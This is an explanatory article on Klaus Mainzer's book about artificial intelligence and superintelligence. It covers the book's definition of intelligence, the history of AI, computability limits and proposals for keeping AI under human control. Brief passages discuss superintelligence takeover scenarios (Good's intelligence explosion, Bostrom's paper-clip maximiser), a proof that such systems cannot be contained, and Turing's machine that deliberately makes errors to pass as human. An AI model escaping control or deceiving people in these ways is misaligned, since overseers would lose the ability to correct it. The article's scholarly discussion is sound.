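# Klaus Mainzer's "Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?" on superintelligence and control

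## What is the book, and how does it explain what AI is?

*Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* ("Artificial Intelligence: When Do the Machines Take Over?") is a short German introduction to artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers by Klaus Mainzer, a philosopher of science in Munich. Springer published it in 2016, an enlarged second edition in 2019 and a third edition in 2026. Mainzer explains the main AI techniques, from logic programs to neural networks, and ends with the prospect of a superintelligence, a hypothetical intelligence that far exceeds human abilities in nearly all fields.

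Mainzer studied mathematics, physics and philosophy and qualified as a professor at the University of Münster. According to *Books*, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) page listing his publications, he then held a chair at Konstanz before becoming founding director of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Informatics at Augsburg. In Munich he directed the Carl von Linde Academy and was founding director of the Munich Center for Technology in Society. Many of his earlier books deal with complex systems and with how much of the world a computer can calculate.

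The book belongs to the series "Technik im Fokus" (Technology in Focus), which also covers subjects such as photovoltaics and 3D printing. In a later volume, Mainzer and Kahle's *Grenzen der KI* (2022), the publisher describes the series as compact introductions to current technical subjects, with the basics, selected applications and foreseeable trends. Mainzer states a more pointed aim in the preface to *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2016), where he calls the book a plea for technology design (*Technikgestaltung*). This means deciding early, by human purposes and values, what a technology should be for and how engineers should build it. He writes that AI must prove itself as a service in society. But he also holds that nobody can judge the social effects of AI without knowing the foundations of its algorithms, so he spends most of the book on how the programs work.

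The first edition has ten chapters. After an introduction and a brief history, Mainzer begins with logical inference and the programming languages PROLOG and LISP. He then covers expert systems, language, evolutionary algorithms, neural networks and social robots, followed by infrastructures such as power grids and factories. He addresses the title question in chapter 10, which is about the path from natural intelligence through artificial intelligence to superintelligence.

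### The working definition

The introduction opens with an ordinary morning. A phone assistant called Susanne wakes the narrator, reads out the day's appointments and reminds the narrator to do the exercise the doctor prescribed. The narrator then takes a self-driving car to Frankfurt, with a newspaper and coffee. Mainzer insists that engineers could already build all of this when he wrote the book, then asks what makes such systems intelligent.

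Mainzer argues that a definition of intelligence should rest on quantities measurable in a system, whether or not the system is human, just as Einstein said that time is what a clock measures. He criticizes the traditional definition of AI as the simulation of intelligent human thought and action. His first objection is that it explains nothing, since nobody has defined "intelligent human thought" either. It also makes humans the measure of intelligence, although evolution has produced many organisms with different degrees of intelligence and technical systems often solve problems in ways no human would.

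Under Mainzer's working definition, a system is intelligent if it can solve problems independently and efficiently. The degree of its intelligence depends on how independently it works, how complex the problem is, and how efficient its procedure is.

This definition of intelligence does not require consciousness, feelings or wishes. Organisms and brains count as intelligent, and so do phones, traffic systems and a factory that organises its own production. Even a thermostat would qualify to a very low degree, because it keeps a room at a set temperature independently and efficiently, though this is a very simple problem. Mainzer does not mention thermostats, but the example fits his view that there is no such thing as "the" intelligence, only degrees of it.

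Mainzer's worked example is the self-driving car. He writes that its degree of intelligence depends on how well it can reach a stated destination independently and efficiently. Independence here means the share of the driving that the car takes over, and he notes that engineers have defined its grades exactly. The drive to Frankfurt illustrates the other two scales, the difficulty of the problem and efficiency. Following an open motorway is fairly simple, but steering round a construction vehicle is harder. The car in the story obeys every traffic rule and still makes better progress than the stressed human drivers who speed, tailgate and flash their headlights. A human still names the destination, though the definition covers only how well a system solves a problem and leaves open who sets it.

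Mainzer has further reasons for not taking humans as the standard. He says human intelligence is a mix of abilities that evolution put together over millions of years, often by accident. Machines overtook people long ago in particular abilities, such as the speed of data processing, without needing consciousness. Stick insects, wolves and humans solve their problems differently, and a swarm solves some that no single animal could. He also makes a comparison with flight, where engineers succeeded once they understood the laws of aerodynamics and then built jet aircraft, which evolution never produced.

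In their 2022 book, Mainzer and Kahle begin from a different starting point. They write that AI is measured against human intelligence, and they introduce Alan Turing's test for machines in the next sentence. This can be read as a report on how the field has usually talked rather than as a change of mind, since a diagram in the same chapter still arranges kinds of AI by "degrees of intelligence".

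Mainzer's definition has a weakness of its own, because it gives three readings where Einstein's clock gives one. Suppose that car A drives on motorways without ever needing a human, but can do nothing else. Car B copes with city traffic, but its driver has to take over several times an hour. A is more independent, but B solves the harder problem, so the definition doesn't settle which is more intelligent. It ranks two systems only when one is at least as good as the other on every scale and better on at least one. Mathematicians call such an arrangement, in which some pairs have no ranking, a partial order. Ranking A and B would require a rule for combining the scales, which the definition doesn't include.

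The rule for combining scores can decide the result. If car A scores 9 out of 10 for independence, 4 for complexity and 8 for efficiency, and car B scores 6, 9 and 5, then simple addition puts A ahead by 21 to 20. If complexity counts double, B leads by 29 to 25.

The individual scales are not always easy to read either. Mainzer says that computer science and engineering can measure complexity and efficiency, which is true for some problems. His chapter on logic, retained in the second edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mainzer, 2019), gives a good example. A program has to find out whether a formula built from "and", "or", "not" and "if" is true whatever statements one puts into it. The program uses a method that J. A. Robinson proposed in 1965. It assumes the opposite, breaks that assumption into simple clauses and cancels contradictory parts against each other until a plain contradiction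 remains. The program always finishes for formulas of this kind, but with known methods the computing time grows exponentially with the number of elementary parts in the formula. This is an exact statement about complexity, but nobody has a comparable figure for crossing Frankfurt in the rush hour. Efficiency depends on whether one measures energy or time. Mainzer rightly says that brains use energy far more efficiently than supercomputers, and that machines beat people at processing speed.

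How much this matters depends on what the definition is used for. Mainzer mainly wants to make the concept of intelligence less dependent on human beings, and for that he only needs intelligence to come in degrees. Superintelligence is also an easy case, because a machine that stood above every human on all three scales, for nearly all problems, would rank higher under any sensible rule. It is harder to rank machines that are far ahead of people in one respect and behind in another, as most of the systems in Mainzer's chapters are.

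### The history of AI in seven pages

Mainzer starts his history with the automaton, which in antiquity meant a device that acts by itself. People at the time saw self-movement as the mark of living things. In late medieval Jewish tradition, the golem was a human-like figure that its makers could "program" with combinations of letters from the *Book of Creation* to protect the Jewish people from persecution. In the baroque period, clockmakers built mechanical dolls that played the piano, drew pictures and wrote sentences.

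The ambition shifts from imitating life to mechanising thought with the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716). He wanted to express all knowledge in a universal symbolic language, so that scholars could settle scientific questions by calculation. He also had a machine for the four basic arithmetic operations, which Mainzer calls the hardware of Leibniz's calculi, but it had no program. Program control came from eighteenth-century textile workshops, where weavers controlled their patterns first with cylinders, like those in musical automata, and then with wooden punched cards.

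Charles Babbage, a British mathematician, applied the idea to calculating machines. His design for an Analytical Engine combined an arithmetic unit made of cogwheels, a store for numbers, a control unit for punched cards, and devices for input and printing. Ada Lovelace, who worked with him, predicted that such an engine could compose music of any length and complexity, but only if people knew how to instruct it to. Mainzer remarks that people return to this condition whenever they argue about the creativity of computers.

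In April 1936 the German engineer Konrad Zuse applied for a patent on automatic calculation. He finished a mechanical computer, the Z1, in 1938 and replaced it in 1941 with the Z3, which used electromechanical relays. Also in 1936, the British logician Alan Turing asked what a mechanical procedure is, regardless of the device that carries it out. His answer was an ideal machine with unlimited storage and only the simplest instructions. Mainzer (2025), in *Grenzen der KI*, an essay that shares its title with the book of 2022, describes it as a tape divided into cells and a device that reads, prints and erases symbols on the tape. According to Church's thesis, which logicians widely accept, such a machine can simulate every digital algorithm.

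Mainzer dates the start of AI research in the narrower sense to 1950, with Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In his account of Turing's test, an observer at a terminal exchanges messages with a partner, and the machine passes if the observer cannot tell whether the partner is a human or a computer. Turing's own game has three players. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman and tries to find out which is which. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Turing also believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Mainzer leaves this figure out and quotes Turing's looser forecast that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of thinking machines without being contradicted.

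Mainzer observes that the machine in Turing's sample dialogue declines to write a sonnet and so fails Lovelace's test of creativity. He thinks this would hardly have shaken Turing, since many humans can't write poems either. Turing himself replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him, and that nobody can be certain their own "original work" did not simply grow from a seed planted by teaching. By 2025 Mainzer held that ChatGPT passes the Turing test in many fields, but he still called it a stochastic machine that recombines patterns, so he evidently does not take passing the test as proof of understanding.

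In 1956 John McCarthy, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and others met at the Dartmouth conference on machine intelligence. Mainzer divides the following thirty years into phases of about a decade each. Until the mid-1960s researchers looked for general methods of problem solving, much as Leibniz had. The General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and Shaw, was meant to establish the general basis of human problem solving, but its practical results were very disappointing. Narrower programs, such as one that solved algebra exercises, did better, and researchers learned that success depended on having suitable knowledge and quick access to it.

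From the mid-1960s, AI researchers turned to specialised programming. They wrote collections of routines for symbolic mathematics, and in 1972 Terry Winograd presented a program that moved coloured blocks with a magnetic arm. The main development of the next decade was expert systems, which store the knowledge of one special field and automatically draw conclusions from it, for example to diagnose an illness. Mainzer explains their limits by comparing two doctors. An old family doctor who has known a household for generations brings different background knowledge to a diagnosis than a young specialist fresh from university, while an expert system has no general background knowledge at all.

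The history in chapter 2 ends in the mid-1980s, with Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, comparing them to the motor cars of 1890, just before mass production. A note refers readers to a German journal for the 1990s. Neural networks, simplified computer models of nerve cells and their connections, appear only in chapter 7, among the techniques, so chapter 2 leaves out the line of research that led to today's chatbots. Mainzer and Kahle later filled the gap. They write that expert systems went out of fashion fairly quickly because real knowledge proved too complicated for the rules and some queries took too long to compute. Early neural networks hardly got beyond toy applications until computers had enough storage and power. The book's working definition of AI has aged better than its history, since systems that learn from examples can satisfy it as easily as those that follow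 rules.

### Errors in the history

Several details in the chapter are wrong, and Mainzer reprinted them in 2019. One is in Turing's dialogue, where the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. In Mainzer's version, the machine replies after half a minute with the correct sum, 105,721. In the original printing of Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in the journal *Mind*, the machine gives the wrong answer, 105,621. Mainzer cites a 1987 German translation, so the translator may have corrected the sum.

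Turing may well have intended the mistake. Later in the paper, he explains that a machine playing the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" into its arithmetic because perfect accuracy would give it away, though he does not mention the dialogue there. Just after the dialogue, Mainzer makes nearly the same point, that people err, deceive and give approximate answers, and that a machine would have to do the same. But the sum is correct in his version of the dialogue, so he loses the best example of this.

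Mainzer also gets some details slightly wrong about the Logic Theorist, an early proof program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. He writes that in 1957 it proved the first 38 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's book on logic. Its makers actually gave it the first 52 theorems, and it proved 38 of them. Mainzer's wording leaves out that the program sometimes searched for a proof and failed to find one. His date is also too late, since *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956), a report from July of that year, had already described the program.

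Mainzer writes that the Czech writer Karel Čapek invented his rebellious robots in a 1923 novel. They come from a play, *R.U.R.*, which was published in November 1920, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Czech word ROBOT celebrates its 100th anniversary this year* (2021). According to another ministry page, an amateur company in Hradec Králové first performed the play on 2 January 1921, three weeks before the National Theatre in Prague did.

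None of these slips affects the working definition or anything Mainzer builds on it, but an inaccuracy in his account of the Turing test matters more. Mainzer writes that Turing proposed to call a machine intelligent *genau dann, wenn* (if and only if) an observer cannot tell it from a human. Turing needed only the "if". He asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. A machine that fails the test may therefore still think, so Turing did not make humans the measure of all intelligence. On this point he is closer to Mainzer's own definition than the history chapter suggests.

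## Does the book expect machines to take over?

Mainzer gives no date for a takeover. In the introduction, he writes that people in American computing centers such as Silicon Valley believe they can predict the "singularity", the moment after which AI will replace humans. He counts this belief among the hopes and fears that influence technological societies and contrasts it with the sober everyday work of AI research.

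The mathematician I. J. Good published the argument behind this belief in 1965, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes it in his 2015 Scientific American essay *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

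Good takes for granted that each improvement leaves room for another of similar size. If every generation of machines is one and a half times as able as the one before, ten generations multiply ability by almost 58, and the growth has no limit. But if each generation gains only half as much as the previous one gained, the total gain never reaches twice the first, so the machines keep improving themselves without an explosion.

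In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen after such an event. As Koch summarises the book, a superintelligence might think better than people, think faster, or consist of many genius-level minds working together, but the difference hardly matters for Bostrom's purposes. The danger depends on the machine's goals. For example, an AI that has to make as many paper clips as possible might turn the whole planet into paper-clip factories.

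Good's argument is conditional and contains no date, so Mainzer's doubts about Silicon Valley's predictions don't apply to it. His objection to superintelligence itself is that it too would be subject to the laws of logic, mathematics and physics. In the preface he calls it an essential insight of the book that supercomputers, however fast, do not change the logical and mathematical foundations. How much this rules out depends on which theorems he has in mind.

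### What no program can work out

The best known of these theorems concerns the halting problem, the problem of finding a general method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. For instance, a program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture stops only if there is one.

Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method. The usual short proof starts by supposing that a program H can do it. H receives the text of a program and an input, and always prints the correct verdict, "stops" or "runs for ever", after a finite time. A programmer could then build H into another program, D. Given the text of any program P, D uses H to find out what P does when given its own text as input. If the verdict is "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs for ever", D stops.

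Now the programmer gives D its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever, and if it outputs "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so H cannot exist.

In the 2025 essay *Grenzen der KI* Mainzer mentions another route, through a number that no program can compute. The construction starts with a numbered list of all programs that print digits. The number's first decimal digit differs from the first digit of program 1, its second from the second digit of program 2, and so on. If program n never prints an nth digit, the number has a 5 in that place. No program on the list prints this number, since each is wrong in at least one place. But a program that solved the halting problem could compute it, by checking for each n whether program n ever prints an nth digit and, if it does, waiting for that digit and writing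 a different one. That program would itself be on the list, which is again a contradiction.

Mainzer derives Gödel's incompleteness theorem from the same result. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no system of axioms and rules can capture all mathematical truths. If a complete system existed, it would have a formal proof for every truth and for nothing false. A computer could then find out whether a program stops by going through all possible proofs in order of length until it reached one that the program stops or one that it doesn't. One of these proofs would have to exist, so the computer would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. Any reliable system of this kind must therefore have gaps. Mathematicians can add new axioms to close a particular gap, but the enlarged system has gaps of its own.

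These results are about what no program can do, however much time it has. Many other problems have a method that always works but takes too long. For example, a formula built from 100 elementary statements has 2^100 combinations of true and false, or about 10^30. A computer that tested a billion billion combinations a second would need about 40,000 years to test them all. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only ten more statements in the same time, because each additional statement doubles the work.

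The resolution method from Mainzer's chapter on logic runs into both kinds of limit. It can be very slow even on the formulas where it always finishes. Mainzer notes in the 2025 essay that once formulas may also contain "all" and "some", the method is certain to finish only in parts of the system. In the other parts, someone watching the program cannot in general know whether it is about to find a proof or will never stop.

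The practical limits are also less secure than the absolute ones. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only moderately with their size, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in such a time. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but the question was still open in early December 2026, according to *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (Quanta Magazine, December 2026). No digital algorithm can get round Turing's theorem, but faster algorithms may exist for many problems that now take too long to solve.

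### Limits for machines and for people

None of this keeps machines below the human level. People cannot solve the halting problem in general either, and a program does not have to be exempt from Gödel's theorem to design a better chip or win an election campaign. Mainzer's own comparison with flight is useful here, since a jet obeys the same laws of aerodynamics as a sparrow and still flies much faster. Koch sees no reason in principle why an AI could not be more intelligent than any living person.

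Physics also rules out very little of what people fear. Koch complains that Bostrom's scenarios are too loosely constrained because so much is physically possible. The complaint applies equally to Mainzer's argument, since a planet full of paper-clip factories would break no law of nature.

The halting problem limits what a superintelligence can compute, but it also makes supervising one harder. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether running it will harm humans.

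Mainzer states that a superintelligence would be subject to the limits, but he doesn't claim that they make AI safe. He concludes that interdisciplinary research into the foundations is necessary to keep the algorithms from getting out of hand, so he evidently thinks that they could. His chapter in Heichele's collection *Mensch – Natur – Technik* (2020) describes such research as necessary for responsible AI, which is a modest and reasonable claim. Knowing what a program cannot do helps engineers avoid promising impossible guarantees, but it doesn't determine what the program will be used for.

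### Overtaking without a single date

Lenzen (2016) quotes Mainzer and several other researchers in *Computer, klüger als der Mensch?*, a January 2016 article in the magazine *Psychologie Heute* on whether computers would become cleverer than people. One of them, Helge Ritter, a professor of neuroinformatics in Bielefeld, firmly expects machines to become more intelligent than humans. He compares the idea that evolution ends with us to the medieval belief that we are at the centre of the world. Mainzer agrees, and says he believes everyone who knows the technology comes to this conclusion.

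Neither of them thought it was about to happen. Ritter calculated that the fastest computer of the time could perform about 1.5 million operations a second for each nerve cell in the brain. He therefore thought the hardware was nearly sufficient, but that researchers lacked detailed knowledge of how the brain works. He added that a fly accidentally locked in his laboratory would still be more complex than any robot there.

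Mainzer defines intelligence by degrees, which makes it difficult to say what a date for machines overtaking people would mean. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and others won against human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and at Go in 2016. In 2017 the program Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat people at poker, a game in which players have incomplete information. According to Mainzer's 2020 chapter, it lost like a beginner at first and then played millions of hands against itself. Yet Lenzen reports that in 2016 machines still had great trouble with puns and with uncorking a wine bottle. A single date for overtaking would therefore depend on which tasks are chosen and how many of them count.

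This is a good objection to the idea that the singularity will happen on a specific date, but a weaker one to the intelligence explosion. In Good's argument, designing intelligent machines matters more than any other task. Once machines surpass people at that, they might overtake them at most remaining tasks within a few years. Intelligence would still come in degrees, but it would increase quickly.

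A "takeover" also concerns who makes the decisions, which no scale of intelligence measures. People can hand decisions over to a system that is far from superintelligent. Mainzer's 2020 chapter describes a good example, high-speed trading, in which algorithms buy and sell within milliseconds, too fast for any human brain to follow. He expects similar software to enter other decisions in business and politics.

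His worries in *Psychologie Heute* are of this kind. He had once thought that scientists might describe the brain in equations and solve them to predict what people would do. By 2016 he believed the equations were unnecessary, because algorithms could find patterns of behaviour in large amounts of data. A quantum physicist had told him that his behaviour was much easier to predict than an elementary particle's, which frightened him. Ritter preferred to speak of surprises rather than dangers and imagined a future hybrid society of humans and machines. Mainzer was more critical and urged people to take their responsibility seriously and keep the algorithms under control before the development harms them.

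Mainzer takes the same position in *Human and machine*, an undated feature in the magazine of the chemical company BASF, where he argues the "pro" side of the question whether superintelligence will outpace us. He thinks a government of "perfect populism" is technically imaginable, since big data can identify the opinions of particular groups very precisely. He takes the debate about such dangers to democracy seriously, though he grants that one could dismiss it as science fiction, and he writes that AI systems must remain our servants. The computer scientist Alan Bundy, arguing the other side, replies that a program that masters a complex game can do only that. He thinks the real danger is that people overrate stupid machines, for example when doctors rely too heavily on them.

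Bundy's description suited the game programs of the time but not later chatbots. Mainzer reports in the 2025 essay that these discuss business plans, write poems and produce passable university coursework. The warning about overrated machines has held up better and is compatible with Mainzer's position, since people can lose control of decisions to a stupid system as well as a clever one.

### Could brain-like or quantum computers escape the limits?

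Some of Mainzer's later work is hard to reconcile with the argument from limits. In the 2025 essay he writes that theory can overcome some limits of digital computability, and that new analogue computers modelled on the brain make this technically possible. TUM is more careful in its description of his book *Artificial Intelligence of Neuromorphic Systems* (2025), writing that analogue computing "theoretically overcomes" the limits. Neuromorphic systems are computers modelled on nerve cells and their connections.

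The reasoning begins with real numbers, many of which have infinitely many digits with no repeating pattern. A digital computer can store only a finite number of these digits. An analogue computer represents a number by a continuous quantity such as a voltage, which in theory captures every digit. Mainzer illustrates the difference with neural networks, where numbers called weights set the strength of the connections. If the weights are whole numbers, a network can do no more than a machine with a fixed, finite memory. With fractions, networks that feed their signals back into themselves can do as much as a Turing machine, and with arbitrary real numbers they can do more.

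The extra power comes from the weights. For example, a weight could be a number whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program on a list of all programs stops, and 0 if it doesn't. A network with exactly this weight could solve the halting problem by reading off the right digit. But the answers are already in the number, and nobody knows how to compute it or build a component with precisely that value.

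Even if someone had such a component by luck, noise would hide nearly all of its digits. If a voltage lies between 0 and 1 volt and random disturbances amount to about a millionth of a volt, a measurement yields about 20 reliable binary digits, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Each further digit requires halving the noise, and nobody can reduce it to zero. The machine would thus contain answers about only 20 programs. With finite precision, a network of fixed size has only a finite number of distinguishable states, so it can compute no more than networks with whole-number weights, and an ordinary computer can simulate it.

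Mainzer also points to a 1951 theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. It provides a method for deciding whether any statement about the real numbers is true, as long as the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical words. Gödel's work rules out such a method for whole numbers. The contrast is real, but it doesn't favour analogue machines, because a digital computer can carry out Tarski's step-by-step method.

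Strictly speaking, Mainzer doesn't contradict himself. Turing's theorem applies to digital procedures, and an ideal analogue computer would still obey mathematics, though different theorems would describe what it can do. But his 2016 statement also included the laws of physics, and noise is part of physics, so the older argument is better on this point. Brain-like hardware has a more believable advantage in energy use. Lenzen puts the brain's consumption at 20 watts, while a supercomputer uses as much electricity as a small town. Computing that uses less energy could bring a superintelligence closer without breaking any of Turing's limits.

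Mainzer's statements about quantum computers also vary. In *Superintelligenz durch Quantencomputer?*, Mainzer (2024) writes that they increase computing capacity exponentially and so overcome practical limits of problem solving, but do not change what is computable in principle. The description of the neuromorphic book, by contrast, places quantum computing among the solutions "beyond the limits of digital Turing computability". The 2024 statement is correct. A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps extremely slowly, so a quantum computer cannot solve the halting problem either.

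Quantum computers offer a practical gain, but its size depends on the problem. For some problems, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors, they need far fewer steps than any published method for ordinary computers. For a blind search through all combinations, the best quantum method needs about the square root of the usual number of steps. With 100 elementary statements, that means 2^50 steps instead of 2^100, but the work still doubles with every two statements added. In the 2025 essay, Mainzer writes that quantum computers can be proved to solve some problems quickly that classical machines cannot. But nobody has proved that classical machines must be slow at factoring, and such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP.

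### Theorems proved by machines

Mainzer briefly adds in his preface that human intelligence has proved the foundations that no supercomputer can change. This is historically right, since Gödel, Turing and Tarski worked without computers. In *Psychologie Heute*, he draws the lesson that people should not undervalue their own judgement, citing the precise insights into mathematical problems that they reached long before there were computers.

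In his 2025 essay, Mainzer still sees a clear difference. He writes that ChatGPT cannot do even the simplest mathematics. It might reproduce the definition of a prime number from its training texts, but it could not use that definition to decide whether a given number is prime.

AI results made this judgement outdated in 2026. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture that month, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The conjecture implies two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis in every dimension. In November, AI was also used to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about how the prime numbers are distributed.

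These successes do not remove the old limits. An AI that writes its proofs in a formal language works within a system of axioms and rules, and Gödel's theorem applies to that system whether a person or a machine searches it. The AI can find proofs that people have missed, but it cannot find proofs that do not exist in the system. Mainzer was therefore right that greater computing power does not change the foundations. But people are no longer the only ones who can produce deep proofs, so the case for human judgement needs other support.

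Machines have even begun to prove limits of computation. Later in November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The familiar school method needs about n^3. For tables with 10,000 rows, that is a billion operations instead of a thousand billion, ignoring constant factors. Many researchers had expected that the exponent could be lowered to 2. The proof rules this out for every method, including any that a superintelligence might invent.

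## How does the book propose to keep AI under human control?

The laws of logic and physics limit what a machine can compute, but people still choose what to build it for. Mainzer therefore combines his argument about limits with a call for technology design. At the end of his introduction, he writes that people should see AI's opportunities but also think carefully about the purpose and benefit for which they develop it. He calls service to society the ethical yardstick for AI.

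Mainzer explained the idea at more length in a May 2019 talk at a Franco-German debate on medicine, published in Rust and Mainzer's *Die Zukunft der Medizin* (2020). Under the traditional approach, developers build what they like and others assess the consequences afterwards. Mainzer thinks this assessment comes too late, because the damage may already be done. For example, a hospital might want a program to coordinate its patients, staff and equipment. Engineers could write one program to keep the scanners busy, or a different one to shorten the wait for the sickest patients. Choosing between them is much easier at the start than after the staff have arranged their work around the wrong one.

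Mainzer concedes that nobody can plan innovation, but he thinks a society can set incentives for the results it wants. He compares this to Germany's social market economy, in which the state sets a framework and companies compete within it. His standard is the dignity of the individual, the highest principle of the German constitution, and in the 2025 essay he adds personal autonomy.

He needs such a yardstick because the word "service" leaves open who benefits. A high-speed trading program serves the bank that owns it, and a surveillance system serves the police. Harm to others matters too. In the foreword to the English edition, *Artificial intelligence*, Mainzer (2020) adds that AI needs an immense amount of energy and must not harm the environment to get it. In his chapter in Heichele's collection, he writes that a circular economy, which returns used goods to production, would be too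 complex to run without AI but would first have to secure the energy that AI consumes.

### Black boxes and responsibility

From the second edition on, the book also discusses the safety of neural networks, because giving a program a good purpose helps little if nobody can tell whether the program will serve it. In the Munich talk, Mainzer introduces the problem with the example of an electric toy car that has sensors all round. When the car hits something, neighbouring sensors fire together, and so do the artificial neurons connected to them. This creates a pattern of connections that represents the obstacle. If the car also has a memory for such collisions, it can learn to avoid them.

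An engineer could trace what happens in a toy network. But practical networks have millions of neurons and billions of connections, and their behaviour depends on all of them together. Statistical physics can describe the trend of the whole system, but it can't identify the local cause of a single decision. Mainzer calls such a network a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but can't follow the reasons in between.

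Mainzer concludes that nobody can settle legal and ethical questions of responsibility as long as causes and effects remain unclear. This goes too far, because German road traffic law generally makes the keeper of a car pay for injuries the car causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A victim can therefore receive compensation without anyone explaining how the car's software reached its decision. Causes do matter for deciding whether the engineers were negligent and for preventing the next accident, since a car that swerved because of low sun needs a different repair from one that swerved because its map was outdated.

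### What tests can show

Mainzer illustrates the danger of faulty software with three cases. Software errors caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. The Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996, and the Boeing 737 Max was the most recent case when he spoke. He notes that many users run only spot tests to save time and money. In the 2025 essay, he writes that testing reveals only the errors somebody happens to find and leaves all other possible errors undetected.

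To see how much testing a low failure rate requires, suppose that a program fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, the chance is close to e^(−pn), which equals 5% when pn is about 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the program fails less than about three times in a thousand. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. Even one in a million may not be good enough, because a system that makes ten million decisions a day would still fail about ten times daily.

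The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Three million video frames from one sunny afternoon amount to far fewer than three million independent trials, since each frame is almost the same as the one before. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the old trials are not direct evidence about the new version.

### What proofs can show

Verification avoids the counting, because a mathematical proof covers every permitted input at once. For example, a speed limiter passes on the requested speed or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. If the request is 130 or less, the limiter passes it on unchanged. If the request is higher, the limiter passes on 130. There are no other cases, so the output never exceeds 130 km/h. The proof holds even if the request comes from a black box. But it covers only the number the limiter passes on, so the car could still go faster downhill or if its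 speedometer were wrong.

For longer proofs, people use a proof assistant, a program that helps them build a proof and checks each step. Mainzer likes to work with one called Coq. His lecture slides, *From Proof Theory to Proof Assistants*, present a proof by Coupet-Grimal and Jakubiec about a circuit that passes data from four inputs to four outputs. When two inputs request the same output, one part of the circuit determines which goes first. The researchers described this part twice, once by its wiring and once by the behaviour they wanted, and had to prove that both descriptions always give the same output.

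They could not check every case because the circuit never stops running. The method is to find a relation between the states of the two descriptions that guarantees equal outputs, then prove that the relation holds at the start and that each step preserves it. This proves that the outputs always agree.

Mainzer argues in the slides that Coq could in principle verify neural networks in the same way, since digital networks are equivalent to such automata. In his chapter in Heichele's collection, he is more cautious and describes general verification as practically impossible. One reason is the size of the networks. In a common type, each neuron either passes a signal on or blocks it, so 60 neurons can have up to 2^60 patterns, more than a billion billion. Some methods can rule out many patterns at once, and Mainzer points out that proofs are possible for some classes of network. For instance,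 engineers can prove that tiny changes to the pixels of a particular photograph will not alter a small network's answer.

This is still very different from proving that a car will recognise every pedestrian, which would require a formal rule for which images contain a pedestrian. The rule would have to include a child half hidden behind a parked van and a man in a carnival costume, but exclude a person on a poster. Nobody has a complete rule, and if somebody did, there would be less reason to train a network. Leucker (2020) argues more generally in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks?* that machine learning is popular precisely because no formal specification exists. Traditional verification therefore doesn't fit, and people first have to turn their informal requirements into formal ones.

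In two of Mainzer's own examples, verification would have helped only if someone had first written down the right requirement. Ariane 5 used navigation software from Ariane 4 that converted a measurement into a number format too small for the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. A valid proof that the software was safe on Ariane 4's flight path would not have saved Ariane 5. The 737 Max's software worked largely as its designers had intended when it pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor.

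### Learning causes as well as correlations

Mainzer wants to combine proofs with causal learning, in which a program looks for causes and effects instead of mere statistical patterns. His medical example is a chemical substance that goes together with shrinking tumours in the data. He says this is no guarantee of a lasting remedy, because one also needs to know the laws by which tumours grow. Some invented numbers show what can go wrong:

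| | Small tumours that shrank | Large tumours that shrank | All that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the substance | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 70 of 100 |
| Without the substance | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 40 of 100 |

Small tumours shrink in 80% of cases and large ones in 30%, with or without the substance, so it has no effect. The totals differ only because doctors gave it mostly to patients with small tumours. A program that compares only the totals would wrongly recommend it. If doctors assigned the substance at random, both groups would have about the same share of small tumours, and about 55% of tumours would shrink in each.

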